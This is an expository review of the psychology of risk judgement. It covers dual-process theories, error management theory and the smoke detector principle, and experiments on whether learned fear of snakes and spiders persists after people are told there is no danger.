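# Evolved danger heuristics and deliberate calculation in human risk judgement

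## Two ways of judging danger, and what it means for one to correct the other

People judge danger in two ways. They react quickly, guided by feeling and simple cues such as height or a sudden noise, and they can also calculate a risk from figures. Two ideas are common in the psychology of risk: that natural selection shaped the quick reactions, and that slower reasoning can correct their errors.

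The two kinds of judgement can disagree within one person. Someone who is afraid of flying may know that, mile for mile, a car is more likely to kill them than an airliner, and may still drive six hundred miles. Epstein (1994), in *Integration of the Cognitive and the Psychodynamic Unconscious*, pointed out that such people recognise their fear as irrational yet feel safer on the road. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, added that, conversely, many people feel little fear of car accidents, though these are more likely than plane crashes.

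Correcting the frightened driver could mean changing the feeling, the estimate or the choice, and each can change separately. The driver's estimate is already right, so repeating the statistics would not improve it. If anything has gone wrong, it is the feeling or the choice. Much confusion about whether "reason can overcome fear" arises because people don't say which of the three they mean.

### The terms

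A heuristic is a simple rule or cue that yields a judgement without weighing all the available information. A tourist uses one when they stay out of a river because no locals are swimming in it, without measuring the current or looking up how many people have drowned there. An evolved danger heuristic is a quick way of judging danger that, according to its proponents, exists because it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

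Intuition is fast judgement that needs little working memory, the limited store in which people hold information while using it. Deliberation is slow, takes effort and uses working memory. Psychologists often call them System 1 and System 2, or Type 1 and Type 2. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) gave up the "System" labels they had helped popularise because the labels falsely suggest that the brain contains exactly two systems. They distinguish the two types by their demand on working memory and by the capacity for hypothetical thinking that it supports. Differences in speed, consciousness and accuracy often accompany this distinction but do not define it.

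Affect is the quick sense that something is good or bad. It ranges from slight distaste for the word "pesticide" to terror. Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, especially proportions and probabilities. Researchers measure it with short tests.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 500 pounds is an expected loss of 50 pence, because 500 × 1/1,000 = 0.50. An insurer who charges two pounds to cover that risk is asking for four times the expected loss. Buying the insurance can still be reasonable, because for someone who would miss the rent, losing 500 pounds may be far more than 500 times as bad as losing one pound. Economists allow for this by replacing each sum of money with its utility, meaning its worth to the person choosing. So a choice that departs from expected value is not necessarily a mistake.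 A better sign of a mistake is that the person who made the choice also considers it the worse option when shown the figures.

Override occurs when deliberation replaces an intuitive response. A person can override an estimate ("that is much rarer than I thought") without changing their choice, or override a choice and stay just as frightened.

### Two claims that need different evidence

The evolutionary claim is about where quick judgements of danger come from, and the correction claim is about what deliberation can do about them. Either could be true without the other, though writers often combine them in a picture of an ancient animal mind with a modern reasoning mind on top of it. An inherited fear could give way after a minute's thought, while a fear learned entirely from newspapers could persist whatever statistics the person sees.

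The speed of an intuition is poor evidence that it evolved. Educated adults can instantly say what half of 100 is, but only because they learned it. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, supposes that most intuitions are learned and then practised until they become automatic, though he allows that some may be innate. Evans and Stanovich treat the "old mind, new mind" hypothesis as an addition that some theorists make to the two-process distinction, and they note that intuitive processing does not always arise in the evolutionarily older parts of the brain.

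Better evidence would be a fear that appears without the relevant experience, or one that people learn more readily for ancient dangers than for equally harmful modern ones. Loewenstein and colleagues gathered candidate examples from rats and humans. Laboratory rats that have never met a cat show fear at the smell of cat fur. Human infants in many cultures begin to fear strangers, usually between four and nine months of age, even if no stranger has harmed them. The researchers inferred a mismatch from such findings: people respond viscerally to a caged snake or a well-fenced height that they know is harmless, but feel little about guns, cars, hamburgers and cigarettes even when they recognise the threat.

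The mismatch is consistent with an evolutionary origin but does not establish one. Most people have sat through thousands of uneventful car journeys, and that experience alone might leave them calm about cars. A full evolutionary case must also explain why fearful individuals left more descendants. The usual explanation is that a false alarm did them less harm than a missed danger.

Testing the correction claim requires a different sort of experiment, in which researchers supply or remove the means of deliberating and see what changes. Evans and Stanovich rest much of their case on such studies, and their clearest example comes from logic. It uses the argument that no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, and therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it does not follow from the premises, which imply instead that some cigarettes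 are not addictive. In the experiments they describe, people accepted arguments of this sort as valid 71% of the time, but only 10% of the time when an argument of the same form led to the conclusion that some millionaires are not rich people.

People were therefore judging the arguments partly by whether they believed the conclusions. When experimenters put them under time pressure, or had them hold something else in working memory, they relied more on belief and their logical accuracy fell. If the extra burden had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more, and guessing would have weakened the influence of both belief and logic. The pattern is decent evidence that deliberation was limiting the influence of belief. But it comes from verbal puzzles, and a person who can set aside a belief about cigarettes while judging a syllogism may be unable to set aside a fear of heights.

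### Rival accounts of how the two relate

Epstein proposed that two systems, which he called experiential and rational, run in parallel and influence each other. The experiential system uses images, stories and feelings. It changes slowly, through repeated or intense experience, and its conclusions seem self-evident to the person who reaches them. The rational system uses words and numbers, requires evidence, and can change as quickly as the arguments do. If Epstein is right, that would help explain why a table of accident rates doesn't reduce a fear of flying, since only the rational system uses information in that form.

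Paul Slovic and colleagues used this pairing in 2004 to explain how people perceive risk. They claimed that the experiential system had enabled humans to survive during their long evolution, thus combining the evolutionary claim with the two-system claim. Slovic's group had also proposed the affect heuristic, the idea that people judge how risky or beneficial a thing is from the feelings it arouses.

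Some of Epstein's evidence is too weak to support his theory. He retold a 1991 news report about an airliner that had to turn back because a mouse appeared on board and passengers ran screaming into the aisles, which put the aircraft in more danger than the mouse did. But the passengers may not have thought about the aircraft at all, so the story does not show that anyone held two judgements at once. The frightened driver is a better example, because the driver has the right estimate and the contrary feeling at the same time.

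Loewenstein and colleagues built their risk-as-feelings thesis on cases of that kind. Earlier theories of choice had mostly treated emotion as an expected consequence of a decision, such as the regret a gambler predicts a loss would bring. Loewenstein and colleagues focused on the fear or dread that people feel while deciding. They argued that such feelings arise partly without calculation, depend on things a calculation leaves out, such as how vividly one can picture the outcome and how soon it will come, and respond only weakly to probability. Feeling and calculation can therefore diverge, and when they do, the feeling often governs behaviour. In describing the affect heuristic, Slovic's group emphasised that people use affect as information in reaching a judgement, whereas Loewenstein and colleagues emphasised that emotion can push people away from the course they themselves consider best.

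In one experiment they report, a researcher offered students a dollar to tell a joke in front of their class the following week. Nine agreed and 49 declined. When the day came, everyone could reconsider. Six of the nine backed out, and none of the 49 volunteered. In a second version, half the students watched two minutes of the horror film *The Shining* before making their first choice. Only 6% of them agreed, compared with 33% of the others.

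The film contained no information about joke-telling, so the gap is hard to explain as a pure calculation of consequences. However, the groups were small (about thirty students each), and the result does not settle how the fear worked. It may have affected the choice directly, or it may have changed the choice by making students expect a worse reception.

The thesis allows that feelings can help people judge risk. Loewenstein and colleagues also discuss a card game in which two decks paid 100 dollars a card but hid occasional losses so large that anyone who kept drawing from them would end up poorer. Two other decks paid 50 dollars a card and were safer. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, returned to the risky decks sooner after a loss than healthy players did and often went bankrupt, although they reportedly understood the game and badly wanted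 to win. Healthy players' skin conductance, a sign of arousal, rose just before they drew from a risky deck, but the patients' did not.

One reading is that the patients knew the risk but could not fear it. Loewenstein and colleagues caution that the damage may also have impaired something other than fear, and that the patients would have had the advantage in a game where the frightening decks paid better in the long run. Fear helps only if it happens to steer people towards the choice with the higher expected value.

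Evans and Stanovich argue that intuition comes first and supplies a default answer, after which deliberation may or may not intervene. Their view is close to that of Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who popularised the terms "System 1" and "System 2". On this view, the frightened traveller may never calculate the risk at all, and the first impression then stands because nothing has challenged it. If both kinds of thinking always ran in parallel, an idea Evans and Stanovich reject, the traveller would be calculating from the start and the two results would compete.

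De Neys disputes an assumption often attached to the default account, that people must deliberate to reach the sound answer. He proposes that people often have a sound intuition and a biased one at the same time, each with its own strength. If one is much stronger, they follow it. If the two are nearly equal, the resulting uncertainty triggers deliberation. A nurse who has worked with infection rates for years might therefore sense at once that a frightening headline is overblown. An observer might think the nurse had reasoned past an instinctive fear, when in fact the sound intuition was stronger than the biased one.

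Other psychologists doubt that there are two kinds of process. Andreas Glöckner has modelled decisions as a single automatic process that combines all the cues into the most coherent interpretation, with deliberation serving only to find or reinterpret cues. Hayes, Stephens and Dunn (2023), in *Unifying theories of reasoning and decision making*, welcomed De Neys's departure from older theories but saw little justification for keeping the distinction. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer had earlier argued that intuition and deliberation both follow rules. Evans and Stanovich answer that two different mechanisms could both follow rules. They are surely right about that, but the one-process view still matters for the study of risk. If it is correct, a statistic that changes someone's mind has worked as one more cue, without a separate faculty overruling the first judgement.

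Gigerenzer is better known for arguing that heuristics are good tools in the right environment. Someone using one of this school's "fast-and-frugal" heuristics checks the most informative cue first and stops as soon as a cue separates the options. In a calculation of expected value, by contrast, a large payoff can make up for a low probability. Hochman (2024), in *Beyond the Surface*, grants that such heuristics predict well under certain conditions, but reports a continuing dispute over whether they describe how people think. In two experiments Hochman ran with a colleague, measures based on weighing all the information predicted people's response times, correct answers and confidence better than two well-known fast-and-frugal rules did, though those measures did not account for the whole process either. These results count against the rules as descriptions of thinking, but leave open whether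 someone who followed them would do well.

Two-process theorists accept that intuition can be right and deliberation biased, though their critics sometimes overlook this. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy, perhaps the most persistent in the field, to blame intuition for all bad thinking and credit deliberation with the good. Much depends on the environment. They call an environment benign when it offers useful cues that people have long practice with and nobody is manipulating. It is hostile when it offers no such cues, or when other people have learned which cues trigger a response and arrange them for profit. Epstein had earlier pointed to cigarette advertising, where an attractive picture competes with a printed health warning. Advertisers pay to create the smoker's quick, effortless good feeling about the brand.

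### Where correction can fail

Suppose an intuition about some danger is mistaken and deliberation could improve on it. Correcting the intuition still takes four steps, and the correction can fail at any of them.

1. *Having the right figure.* The person may never have seen it, or may have seen it in a form they cannot use. Numeracy matters most here.
2. *Noticing that it conflicts with intuition.* Someone can know the accident rates perfectly well and not think of them while booking a ticket.
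3. *Changing the estimate.* A person may notice the conflict and side with the first impression anyway. Extra thought does not guarantee a better result, because people also use deliberation to find reasons for what they already felt.
4. *Acting on the changed estimate.* The frightened driver who believes the statistics has got this far and no further.

Research on reasoning errors makes similar distinctions among the first three. *The whys and whens of individual differences in thinking biases* attributes differences in how biased people are to failures of storage, monitoring and inhibition, which roughly mean lacking the relevant knowledge, missing the conflict, and being unable to hold back the first answer. *Cognitive abilities, monitoring, and control explain individual differences in heuristics and biases* (2016) likewise separates the ability to construct a correct response from the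 checking that catches a wrong one. A logic puzzle ends with the answer, but a judgement about danger often has to be followed by an action, such as boarding the plane, and people can still back out at that point, as the students did who had been going to tell a joke.

A feeling may persist through all four steps. A nervous passenger can know the risk of a crash, see that it contradicts the dread, accept that the flight is safe and board the plane, and still grip the armrest at every bump. Clinicians who treat anxiety disorders constantly see this in patients who know they have little to fear.

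## Why natural selection can favour too much alarm

An alarm that works perfectly could still be wrong most of the time, so frequent reactions when nothing is wrong don't prove that anxious patients have a faulty alarm, even when they know they have little to fear. If reacting to an absent danger (a false alarm) means only a short run, but failing to react to a real one (a miss) can be fatal, an animal that ran only when it was sure would not live long.

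### The cost of running and the cost of staying

An antelope hears a noise behind a bush. If it runs away, it loses C in energy and missed grazing. If it stays, it loses nothing if the wind made the noise, but L if a predator did. Suppose the probability of a predator is p, and running always saves the antelope. The antelope then loses C every time it runs and p × L on average when it stays, so running is the better choice when C < p × L, which is the same as p > C/L.

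If C is 1 and L is 100, the antelope should run whenever the probability of a predator exceeds 1 per cent. If it hears 100 noises that each carry exactly that probability, it loses 100 units by running from all of them, and on average 99 of the runs are false alarms. It also loses an average of 100 units by staying every time, because on average one of the noises comes from a predator. At 2 per cent, it still loses 100 units by running but an average of 200 by staying, even though on average 98 of the 100 runs are unnecessary.

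The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs:

| Situation | C | L | Run if p exceeds | False alarms at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 100 | 1% | 99 in 100 |
| Deadlier predator | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 999 in 1,000 |
| Running means leaving the only waterhole | 10 | 100 | 10% | 90 in 100 |
| Predator that can only injure | 1 | 10 | 10% | 90 in 100 |

If running saves the antelope only half the time, it prevents only half the expected loss, so the threshold in the starting case doubles to 2 per cent.

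The last column describes only noises right at the threshold. The antelope also runs from roars, which are far more likely than rustles to come from a lion, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all its runs. How much smaller depends on how common predators are and how well the antelope can tell their noises from harmless ones.

### The smoke detector principle

In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse (2005) imagined an impala that uses 300 kilocalories when it flees in panic and suffers harm equivalent to 300,000 kilocalories if it is attacked. Fleeing is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 1,000. Nesse and George Williams had named this result the smoke detector principle in 1994. People accept a smoke detector that goes off when toast burns because they want one that never misses a fire.

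Nesse then used signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise. Suppose that predators make one noise in ten, and that their noises are on average two standard deviations louder than harmless ones. If failing to flee from a predator is still a thousand times as harmful as fleeing, the best policy is to run from 99.96% of predators and 91% of harmless noises. About 89% of all flights are then false alarms. Even if the difference in loudness were twice as large, making predators easier to identify, 65% of flights would be false alarms under the best policy.

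These figures are illustrations. Nesse could not find measurements of how much the cues of real danger overlap with harmless ones for any biological defence, and pointed out that the harm from failing to flee is hard to estimate. The evidence offered for the principle comes mostly from medicine. Doctors routinely prescribe drugs that block coughing, fever, vomiting and anxiety, and their patients seldom come to harm, as one would expect if most episodes of these defences are unnecessary. Occasionally the harm is serious, as when codeine suppresses a cough and pneumonia follows. Nesse allows that the same pattern would appear if the body had other defences in reserve.

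The principle implies that the threshold for alarm should change with experience. Repeated harmless encounters should raise it, and each narrow escape should lower it. Nesse suggested that panic disorder may be this adjustment running out of control. On this account, a person who has a panic attack reacts as if they had met a real danger, which makes them easier to alarm and the next attack more likely. *Fear and Fitness* (Marks and Nesse, 1994) had also raised the possibility of a disorder of too little anxiety, which people would have no reason to look for if they thought of anxiety only as a nuisance.

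Optimal alarm can still be unpleasant, because natural selection works on survival and reproduction, not comfort. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse calls the many false alarms normal and optimal but also "terribly distressing".

### Error management theory

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extended the reasoning from defences to judgements in general. Under uncertainty, making one kind of error less often means making the other kind more often. They argued that if one error was repeatedly more harmful to our ancestors than the other, selection should have biased human judgement towards the less harmful one, even if that meant more errors overall.

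Haselton and Buss predicted that people would lean towards whichever error did less harm, rather than always towards caution, and they tested this on courtship. They reasoned that an ancestral man lost more by missing a woman's sexual interest than by imagining it, whereas an ancestral woman lost more by trusting a man who would desert her than by doubting one who would stay. Men should therefore overestimate women's interest, and women should underestimate men's commitment. Other researchers had already documented the first bias, but the second was a new prediction. In a study of 217 students, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, and men rated it at 3.96. Nobody can measure intentions directly, so the women may have been right. In a second study, women rated men's commitment lower than men rated either their own or other men's.

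Haselton and Buss also predicted that men would not overestimate the sexual interest of their own sisters, and the men in the second study did not. This is weaker support than it seems, because people tend not to think of their siblings sexually anyway. Haselton and Buss acknowledged this problem and proposed a better test, in which men would judge the smiles of women past childbearing age.

Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, applied the theory to danger again, using the example of a person who sees something that could be a snake or a stick. There are nine sticks for every snake, a needless step back does 1 unit of harm, and overlooking a snake does up to 50. At 50, they calculated, the person should treat the object as a snake even when what they see is more than five times as likely to come from a stick. That ratio covers only the visual evidence. When the greater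 number of sticks is also counted, the odds against a snake are about 50 to 1, so the person should step back when the probability of a snake is roughly 2 per cent, which is close to C/L. By the same formula, if snakes are rare and nearly harmless, the person should demand strong evidence before reacting.

Haselton and Nettle's best evidence about danger comes from hearing. In experiments by J. G. Neuhoff, listeners judged sounds growing louder, like those of an approaching object, to be moving faster than matched fading sounds, and to be closer than fading sounds at the same distance. Getting ready too early does less harm than getting ready too late, which could mean being hit. Haselton and Nettle also predicted that darkness would increase this effect, and that people would show the same biases towards big cats and crocodiles as towards snakes and spiders.

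### Biased action or biased belief?

The antelope in the derivation knows that the chance of a predator is 2 per cent, and it runs because 2 per cent is enough. In *The Subtleties of Error Management*, McKay and Efferson (2010) used this point to object that harmful misses justify biased action but do not by themselves justify biased belief, since a creature with accurate beliefs can simply act at a low threshold.

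Their example is a film star in a bar. Suppose that 2% of women would welcome his advances, that he knows this exactly, and that missing an opportunity is so much worse for him than a slap in the face that a 1% chance of success is enough to justify an approach. He will approach every woman he meets, and 98% will turn him down. His beliefs are accurate, but an observer might conclude that he overestimates his appeal.

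McKay and Efferson traced the confusion to Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". On that definition, anyone who steps back from a stick believes it is a snake, which leaves no room to ask how likely they think a snake is. McKay and Efferson observed that if error management theory is only the claim that people lean towards the less harmful error, it already follows from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice.

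A distorted belief can also do harm. Suppose the antelope overestimates every probability tenfold and still runs when its estimate reaches 1 per cent. It will now run when the true probability is 0.1 per cent, losing 1 unit each time to avoid an average loss of 0.1 units. The threshold was already low because of the harm of a miss, so inflating the estimate as well counts that harm twice.

The main reply was *The evolution of error* (2013), by Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, including Haselton. They accepted that an animal able to estimate consequences and probabilities accurately could manage its errors through cautious action alone. But they argued that real animals often cannot keep track of those quantities, and that selection can only modify the brains animals already have. A biased belief might use fewer resources than an accurate one, work faster, or evolve more easily from existing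 machinery. It might also be the best design selection can reach if every route to a better one requires passing through worse ones.

McKay and Efferson had themselves said that the theory needed some constraint of this kind, so the two sides partly agree. But the reply only lists things that might have happened, and showing that one of them did happen would require finding the constraint. McKay and Efferson also saw a problem for the many evolutionary psychologists who think the mind consists of specialised modules. If a module for detecting snakes works independently of the rest, it is less clear what would have stopped selection from making it accurate. McKay and Dennett did argue in *The Evolution of Misbelief* that some false beliefs are adaptive in themselves, but they meant positive illusions, such as an inflated view of one's own abilities, which make people bolder.

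Neuhoff's listeners are better evidence against the objection than fleeing animals are, because their estimates were biased even though they were only reporting what they heard and had nothing to dodge. McKay and Efferson would reply that an accurate estimate of the arrival time, combined with a habit of getting ready early, would have served our ancestors even better. That may be true, but it is an argument about the best design and doesn't change the finding that the listeners' estimates were biased.

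Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, separated the two explanations in a mathematical model and an experiment. In the model, unequal present costs changed choices greatly, whether or not beliefs were accurate, and a small inequality was enough to produce most of the change. An inherited bias in interpreting evidence had more limited effects. Unless the bias was strong, beliefs still tended to move towards the truth as evidence came in. In the experiment, present costs again affected choices, but a prompt meant to activate one proposed inherited bias, the tendency to see a purposeful agent behind events, had no detectable effect. The prompt may have failed to activate the bias, so this result is only modest evidence against inherited biases.

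### When calculation has nothing to correct

When a hiker jumps back from a stick, an observer can't tell from the jump alone how likely the hiker thought a snake was. The hiker may have been sure it was a snake, or may have put the chance at 2 per cent and jumped because jumping takes little effort. In the second case, being told that 98 such shapes in 100 are sticks would not and should not change the estimate or the choice. To find out whether someone has made a mistake that figures could correct, a researcher has to ask for their estimate as well as watch what they do.

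Calculation can correct a choice even when the estimate of the danger is right, because the threshold also depends on C and L. Nesse's example is the rule against parking beside fire hydrants. The chance that firefighters will need a particular hydrant on a particular day is below 1 in 100,000, and each empty space is a very small loss. But Nesse suspected that decades of lost parking add up to far more than the easier access is worth, and that towns would be safer if they charged for the spaces and gave the money to the fire department. Someone persuaded by that argument would change the policy while keeping the same estimate of the fire risk.

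### Mismatch

Mismatch occurs when a threshold that suited ancestral conditions persists after the losses at stake have changed. Suppose selection set the threshold for stepping back from a snake at a 1 per cent chance of a bite, when a bite meant a loss of 100 units and stepping back a loss of 1. If antivenom and a nearby hospital reduce the loss from a bite to 10 units, the right threshold rises to 10 per cent. A person who still reacts at 1 per cent will lose on average each time they step back when the chance of a bite is between 1 and 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, for instance, they lose 1 unit to avoid an expected loss of half a unit.

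Nesse gives the example of heart failure. When the heart cannot pump enough blood, the change in pressure causes the kidneys to retain fluid, which makes the condition worse. In ancestral environments, low pressure usually came from dehydration, and retaining fluid was the right response. Doctors now prescribe diuretics to counteract the fluid retention.

With fears, it is much easier to invent an explanation afterwards. Haselton and Nettle open with two proverbs, "better safe than sorry" and "nothing ventured, nothing gained", and their theory can account for both. This is a strength only if someone has worked out in advance which error does more harm. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, which applies the theory to people's sense that others understand them, states that the theory does not by itself predict the direction of a bias, and that the difference in harm between the two errors is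 an assumption. People tend to underestimate their risk of illness, which seems to be the opposite of what the theory implies if false alarms do little harm. Haselton and Nettle replied that people are really being optimistic about their own efforts to stay healthy. They may be right, but they offered that explanation after the finding was known. Johnson and colleagues went further and suggested that most if not all psychological biases would fit the theory, but a bias is weaker evidence for a theory that can accommodate so many.

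To make a convincing case for mismatch, researchers would first have to estimate how much each kind of error harmed our ancestors, without relying on the bias they want to explain. They would then have to rule out explanations based on the harm these errors do today or on ordinary learning. Haselton and Nettle cite experiments by Mark Schaller and colleagues in which darkness strengthened ethnic stereotypes about violence but hardly affected stereotypes about laziness or ignorance. The effect is specific to threat, as error management theory requires. However, people today also learn that dark streets can be dangerous, so the experiments cannot show that the response is inherited.

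McKay and Efferson's advice on experimental design can help rule out present incentives as an explanation. They recommend arranging payoffs so that a biased belief and an accurate one lead to different choices, and acting on the biased belief loses money. To apply this to danger, researchers could pay people to judge how often a shock follows a picture of a snake or of a damaged electrical socket, with equal penalties for guessing too high and too low. If people overestimated only for the snake, and kept doing so while losing money, present incentives could not explain the error. Learning still could, unless researchers found the same result in people with little experience of snakes. Only then would the specialised "fear module" that some psychologists propose for such dangers be clearly the better explanation.

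## Fear of snakes and spiders after being told there is no danger

*Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Öhman and Mineka, 2001) describes a fear module, an inherited brain system that snakes, spiders and other ancient dangers easily set off and that conscious thought can do little to stop. If this module exists, people should still fear a snake that they know cannot hurt them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this prediction by teaching volunteers to fear a picture and then telling them that the danger is over.

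### Creating a fear and then contradicting it

In fear conditioning, an experimenter pairs a harmless signal with something unpleasant until the signal alone produces a fear response. Typically, a volunteer watches two pictures, shown in turn for about eight seconds each. An electric shock, uncomfortable but not painful, follows one (the danger picture) and never the other (the safe picture). After ten or so showings of each, most people react more strongly to the danger picture. Researchers measure the difference between the two reactions because shocks make people react more strongly to everything, including the safe picture.

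Researchers usually measure skin conductance. Arousal makes the sweat glands in the hand more active, so a weak current passes through the skin more easily. The measure is sensitive but not specific to fear. Luck and Lipp (2016) point out in *Instructed Extinction in Human Fear Conditioning* that skin conductance rises in the same way when the signal predicts something that isn't unpleasant. Some researchers therefore also record heart rate, or how hard people blink at a sudden noise, since people blink harder while looking at something they find unpleasant. Others ask volunteers how likely they think a shock is, which measures the estimate, or how pleasant they find the picture, which measures affect.

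If the experimenter keeps showing the danger picture without shocks, the response fades, which is called extinction. Extinction doesn't seem to erase the original learning, because the fear often returns after a break, in a different room or after one more shock.

In instructed extinction, the experimenter tells the volunteers after the learning phase that there will be no more shocks, and usually removes the shock electrode as well. Luck and Lipp found no difference between removing the electrode and leaving it on. The first few showings after the announcement matter most, because the volunteers have had little chance to learn from experience that the picture is now safe. If their fear drops further than that of people who heard no announcement, the information must have caused the extra drop.

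Telling people that no more shocks are coming usually stops their fear response to tones, lights and neutral pictures. In 1938 O. H. Mowrer reported that he could switch the response on and off by attaching and detaching the shock electrode. The clearest exceptions come from experiments in the 1960s by Wagner Bridger and Irwin Mandel, whose participants kept reacting to the danger signal after being told that the shocks were over. These experiments used shocks so painful that about a tenth of the participants refused to continue.

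Even when the announcement works, it does not change every part of the fear at once. Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt conditioned people to fear simple shapes. After the announcement, the volunteers immediately stopped expecting a shock, and their skin conductance no longer differed between the two shapes. They still blinked harder at the danger shape the first time it appeared, but no longer did so by the third. In Luck and Lipp's experiments with neutral faces, the arousal disappeared, but volunteers continued to rate the danger face as less pleasant than the safe one. So a feeling can outlast a corrected estimate of danger even when the signal has no ancestral meaning, and researchers need more than this persistence to show that fear of snakes is special.

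### Preparedness

Öhman and Mineka built on a theory that Martin Seligman had put forward in 1970 and 1971. Learning theorists had generally assumed that an animal could learn to associate any signal with any outcome about equally easily. Seligman doubted this, partly because people tend to develop phobias of things like animals and heights, and seldom of electrical sockets, which can also kill. He proposed that evolution had prepared primates to learn certain fears very readily, such as the fear of snakes, though they are not born with them. A single bad experience might be enough to create a prepared fear, which would then resist extinction and respond little to rational argument.

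Öhman and Mineka proposed a fear module with four properties. It is selective, responding most readily to things that threatened our ancestors. It is automatic, so it can start before a person has consciously recognised the threat. It is encapsulated, or "relatively impenetrable to cognitive control", so once started it tends to run its course whatever the person thinks. It has its own brain circuit, centred on the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that humans share with other mammals. Öhman and Mineka compared these properties to the signs of a disease, because no single one proves that the module evolved, but all four together would make a strong case.

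They expected encapsulation because the circuit is far older than language and conscious thought, and because an animal that stopped to think might not survive a real threat. They did allow fear to influence thought, so that a frightened person might overestimate the chance of harm. The word "relatively" makes their theory compatible with a fear that shrinks after reassurance but does not vanish, and therefore harder to refute.

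Their evidence for selectivity began with experiments by Öhman's group in the 1970s. A response learned from one shock paired with a picture of an ancestral threat persisted through ten showings without shocks, whereas a response learned from five shocks paired with a neutral picture did not. Edwin Cook, Robert Hodes and Peter Lang later found that volunteers' hearts sped up at the sight of snakes and spiders that had been paired with a shock, but slowed down for flowers and mushrooms paired with one. The heart typically slows when people pay attention and speeds up when they prepare to defend themselves, so the volunteers may have learned something closer to real fear of the animals.

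None of this shows that the difference is inherited. Adults have heard bad things about snakes all their lives, and their harmless experiences with flowers and cars make it harder for them to learn to fear either later. Similarly, children who have had several uneventful dental visits are less likely to become anxious after a painful one. To rule out both kinds of experience, researchers needed subjects who had never seen a snake or a flower.

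### Monkeys who learned fear from films

Rhesus monkeys raised in the wild are terrified of snakes, but those raised in laboratories are not. In the 1980s Mineka, Michael Cook and their colleagues found that laboratory monkeys became afraid just by watching a wild-reared monkey react to a snake. About eight minutes of watching produced the full effect. The laboratory monkeys' fear was nearly as intense as that of the monkey they had watched, and it had not weakened three months later.

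Cook and Mineka then asked whether monkeys would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. They edited film of a monkey panicking at a real snake and staying calm beside wooden blocks into two versions. In the first, the monkey seemed to panic at a toy snake and stay calm beside artificial flowers. The second swapped the two objects, so that the same panic seemed to be a reaction to the flowers. After twelve sessions, the monkeys who had seen the first film feared toy snakes, while those who had seen the second feared neither flowers nor snakes. A similar pair of films produced fear of a toy crocodile but not of a toy rabbit.

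Cook and Mineka tested whether monkeys found flowers hard to notice or remember by using the same flowers and toy snakes as signals for food. Monkeys learned about the flowers as readily as about the toy snakes.

Graham Davey, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, objected that the monkey in the film had actually been reacting to a snake, so its behaviour might have included a signal meaning "snake", which would make no sense when the film showed a flower instead. Öhman and Mineka replied that vervet monkeys have such signals but nobody has found them in rhesus monkeys. They added that an inbuilt signal for snakes would support an evolutionary explanation.

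These experiments are the best evidence for preparedness, because animals with no experience of either object learned to fear one and not the other. But they only address how a fear starts. Encapsulation has to be tested on people, because a monkey cannot be told that the snake is a toy.

### Telling people that the shocks are over

In 1977 Kenneth Hugdahl and Öhman conditioned one group of volunteers with pictures of snakes and spiders and another with circles and triangles. They then told half of each group that there would be no more shocks. Among those told, the volunteers who had learned to fear a circle or a triangle stopped reacting to it differently from the safe shape, but those who had learned to fear a snake or a spider kept reacting to it throughout the extinction phase.

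Skin conductance during an eight-second picture has an early part, which mainly reflects noticing the picture, and a later part, which mainly reflects waiting for the shock. Luck and Lipp report that Hugdahl and Öhman's result appeared only in the early part. In the later part, the difference between danger and safe pictures persisted for the circles and triangles, with or without the announcement, but was absent for the snakes and spiders. When Ottmar Lipp and Mark Edwards repeated the experiment in 2002, they also found that fear of snakes and spiders persisted after the announcement, but in the later part of the response. Because the two experiments found the effect in different parts of the response, they support each other less than their shared conclusion suggests.

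Joaquim Soares and Öhman (1993) also tested whether the learned response was automatic. In the extinction phase, some volunteers saw each picture for only 30 thousandths of a second before a scrambled image replaced it, too briefly for them to say what it was. The announcement removed the learned response to flowers and mushrooms. The response to snakes and spiders persisted after the announcement, even in people who couldn't consciously identify the pictures, but it was weaker than in people who hadn't heard the announcement.

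In another version of the experiment, Hugdahl gave one group no shocks and only warned them that a shock might follow one of the pictures. The warning was enough to produce the response. When he withdrew it, the response to circles and triangles disappeared, but the response to snakes and spiders remained. This result is hard to reconcile with a simple view of the fear as independent of language, since words alone had created it.

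Luck and Lipp list eight experiments up to 2016 that tested whether fear of snakes and spiders persists after people are told there is no danger. It persisted in six. The other two come from Cook, Hodes and Lang, who found in 1986 that telling people removed this fear along with the other fears tested. Heart rate measurements confirmed the result in one of the two experiments. Fear of angry faces, which evolution has also supposedly prepared people to learn, likewise subsided after people were told there was no danger when researchers tested it directly.

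### Snakes compared with guns

If evolution explains the special status of snakes, modern dangers should not share it. Early comparisons, in which participants were not told that there was no danger, mostly supported this prediction. Fear of snakes and spiders faded more slowly than fear of electrical sockets in one experiment, and fear of snakes faded more slowly than fear of guns in another. But in a third, by Hugdahl and Bjørn Helge Johnsen, fear of guns pointed at the viewer and paired with a loud noise was as persistent as fear of snakes paired with a shock. Öhman and Mineka answered that pointed guns had provoked strong reactions before the conditioning began, and that intense cultural learning could give a modern object access to the evolved fear module. The second point may be true, but it means that equally persistent fear of a modern object no longer counts against the theory.

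Another weakness of most instructed-extinction experiments is that one group saw only snakes and spiders and the other only harmless things, so the first group may simply have been more anxious throughout. Luck, Patterson and Lipp (2020), in *"Prepared" fear or socio-cultural learning?*, avoided this by showing each person both dangerous and harmless pictures, or pictures of both snakes and guns.

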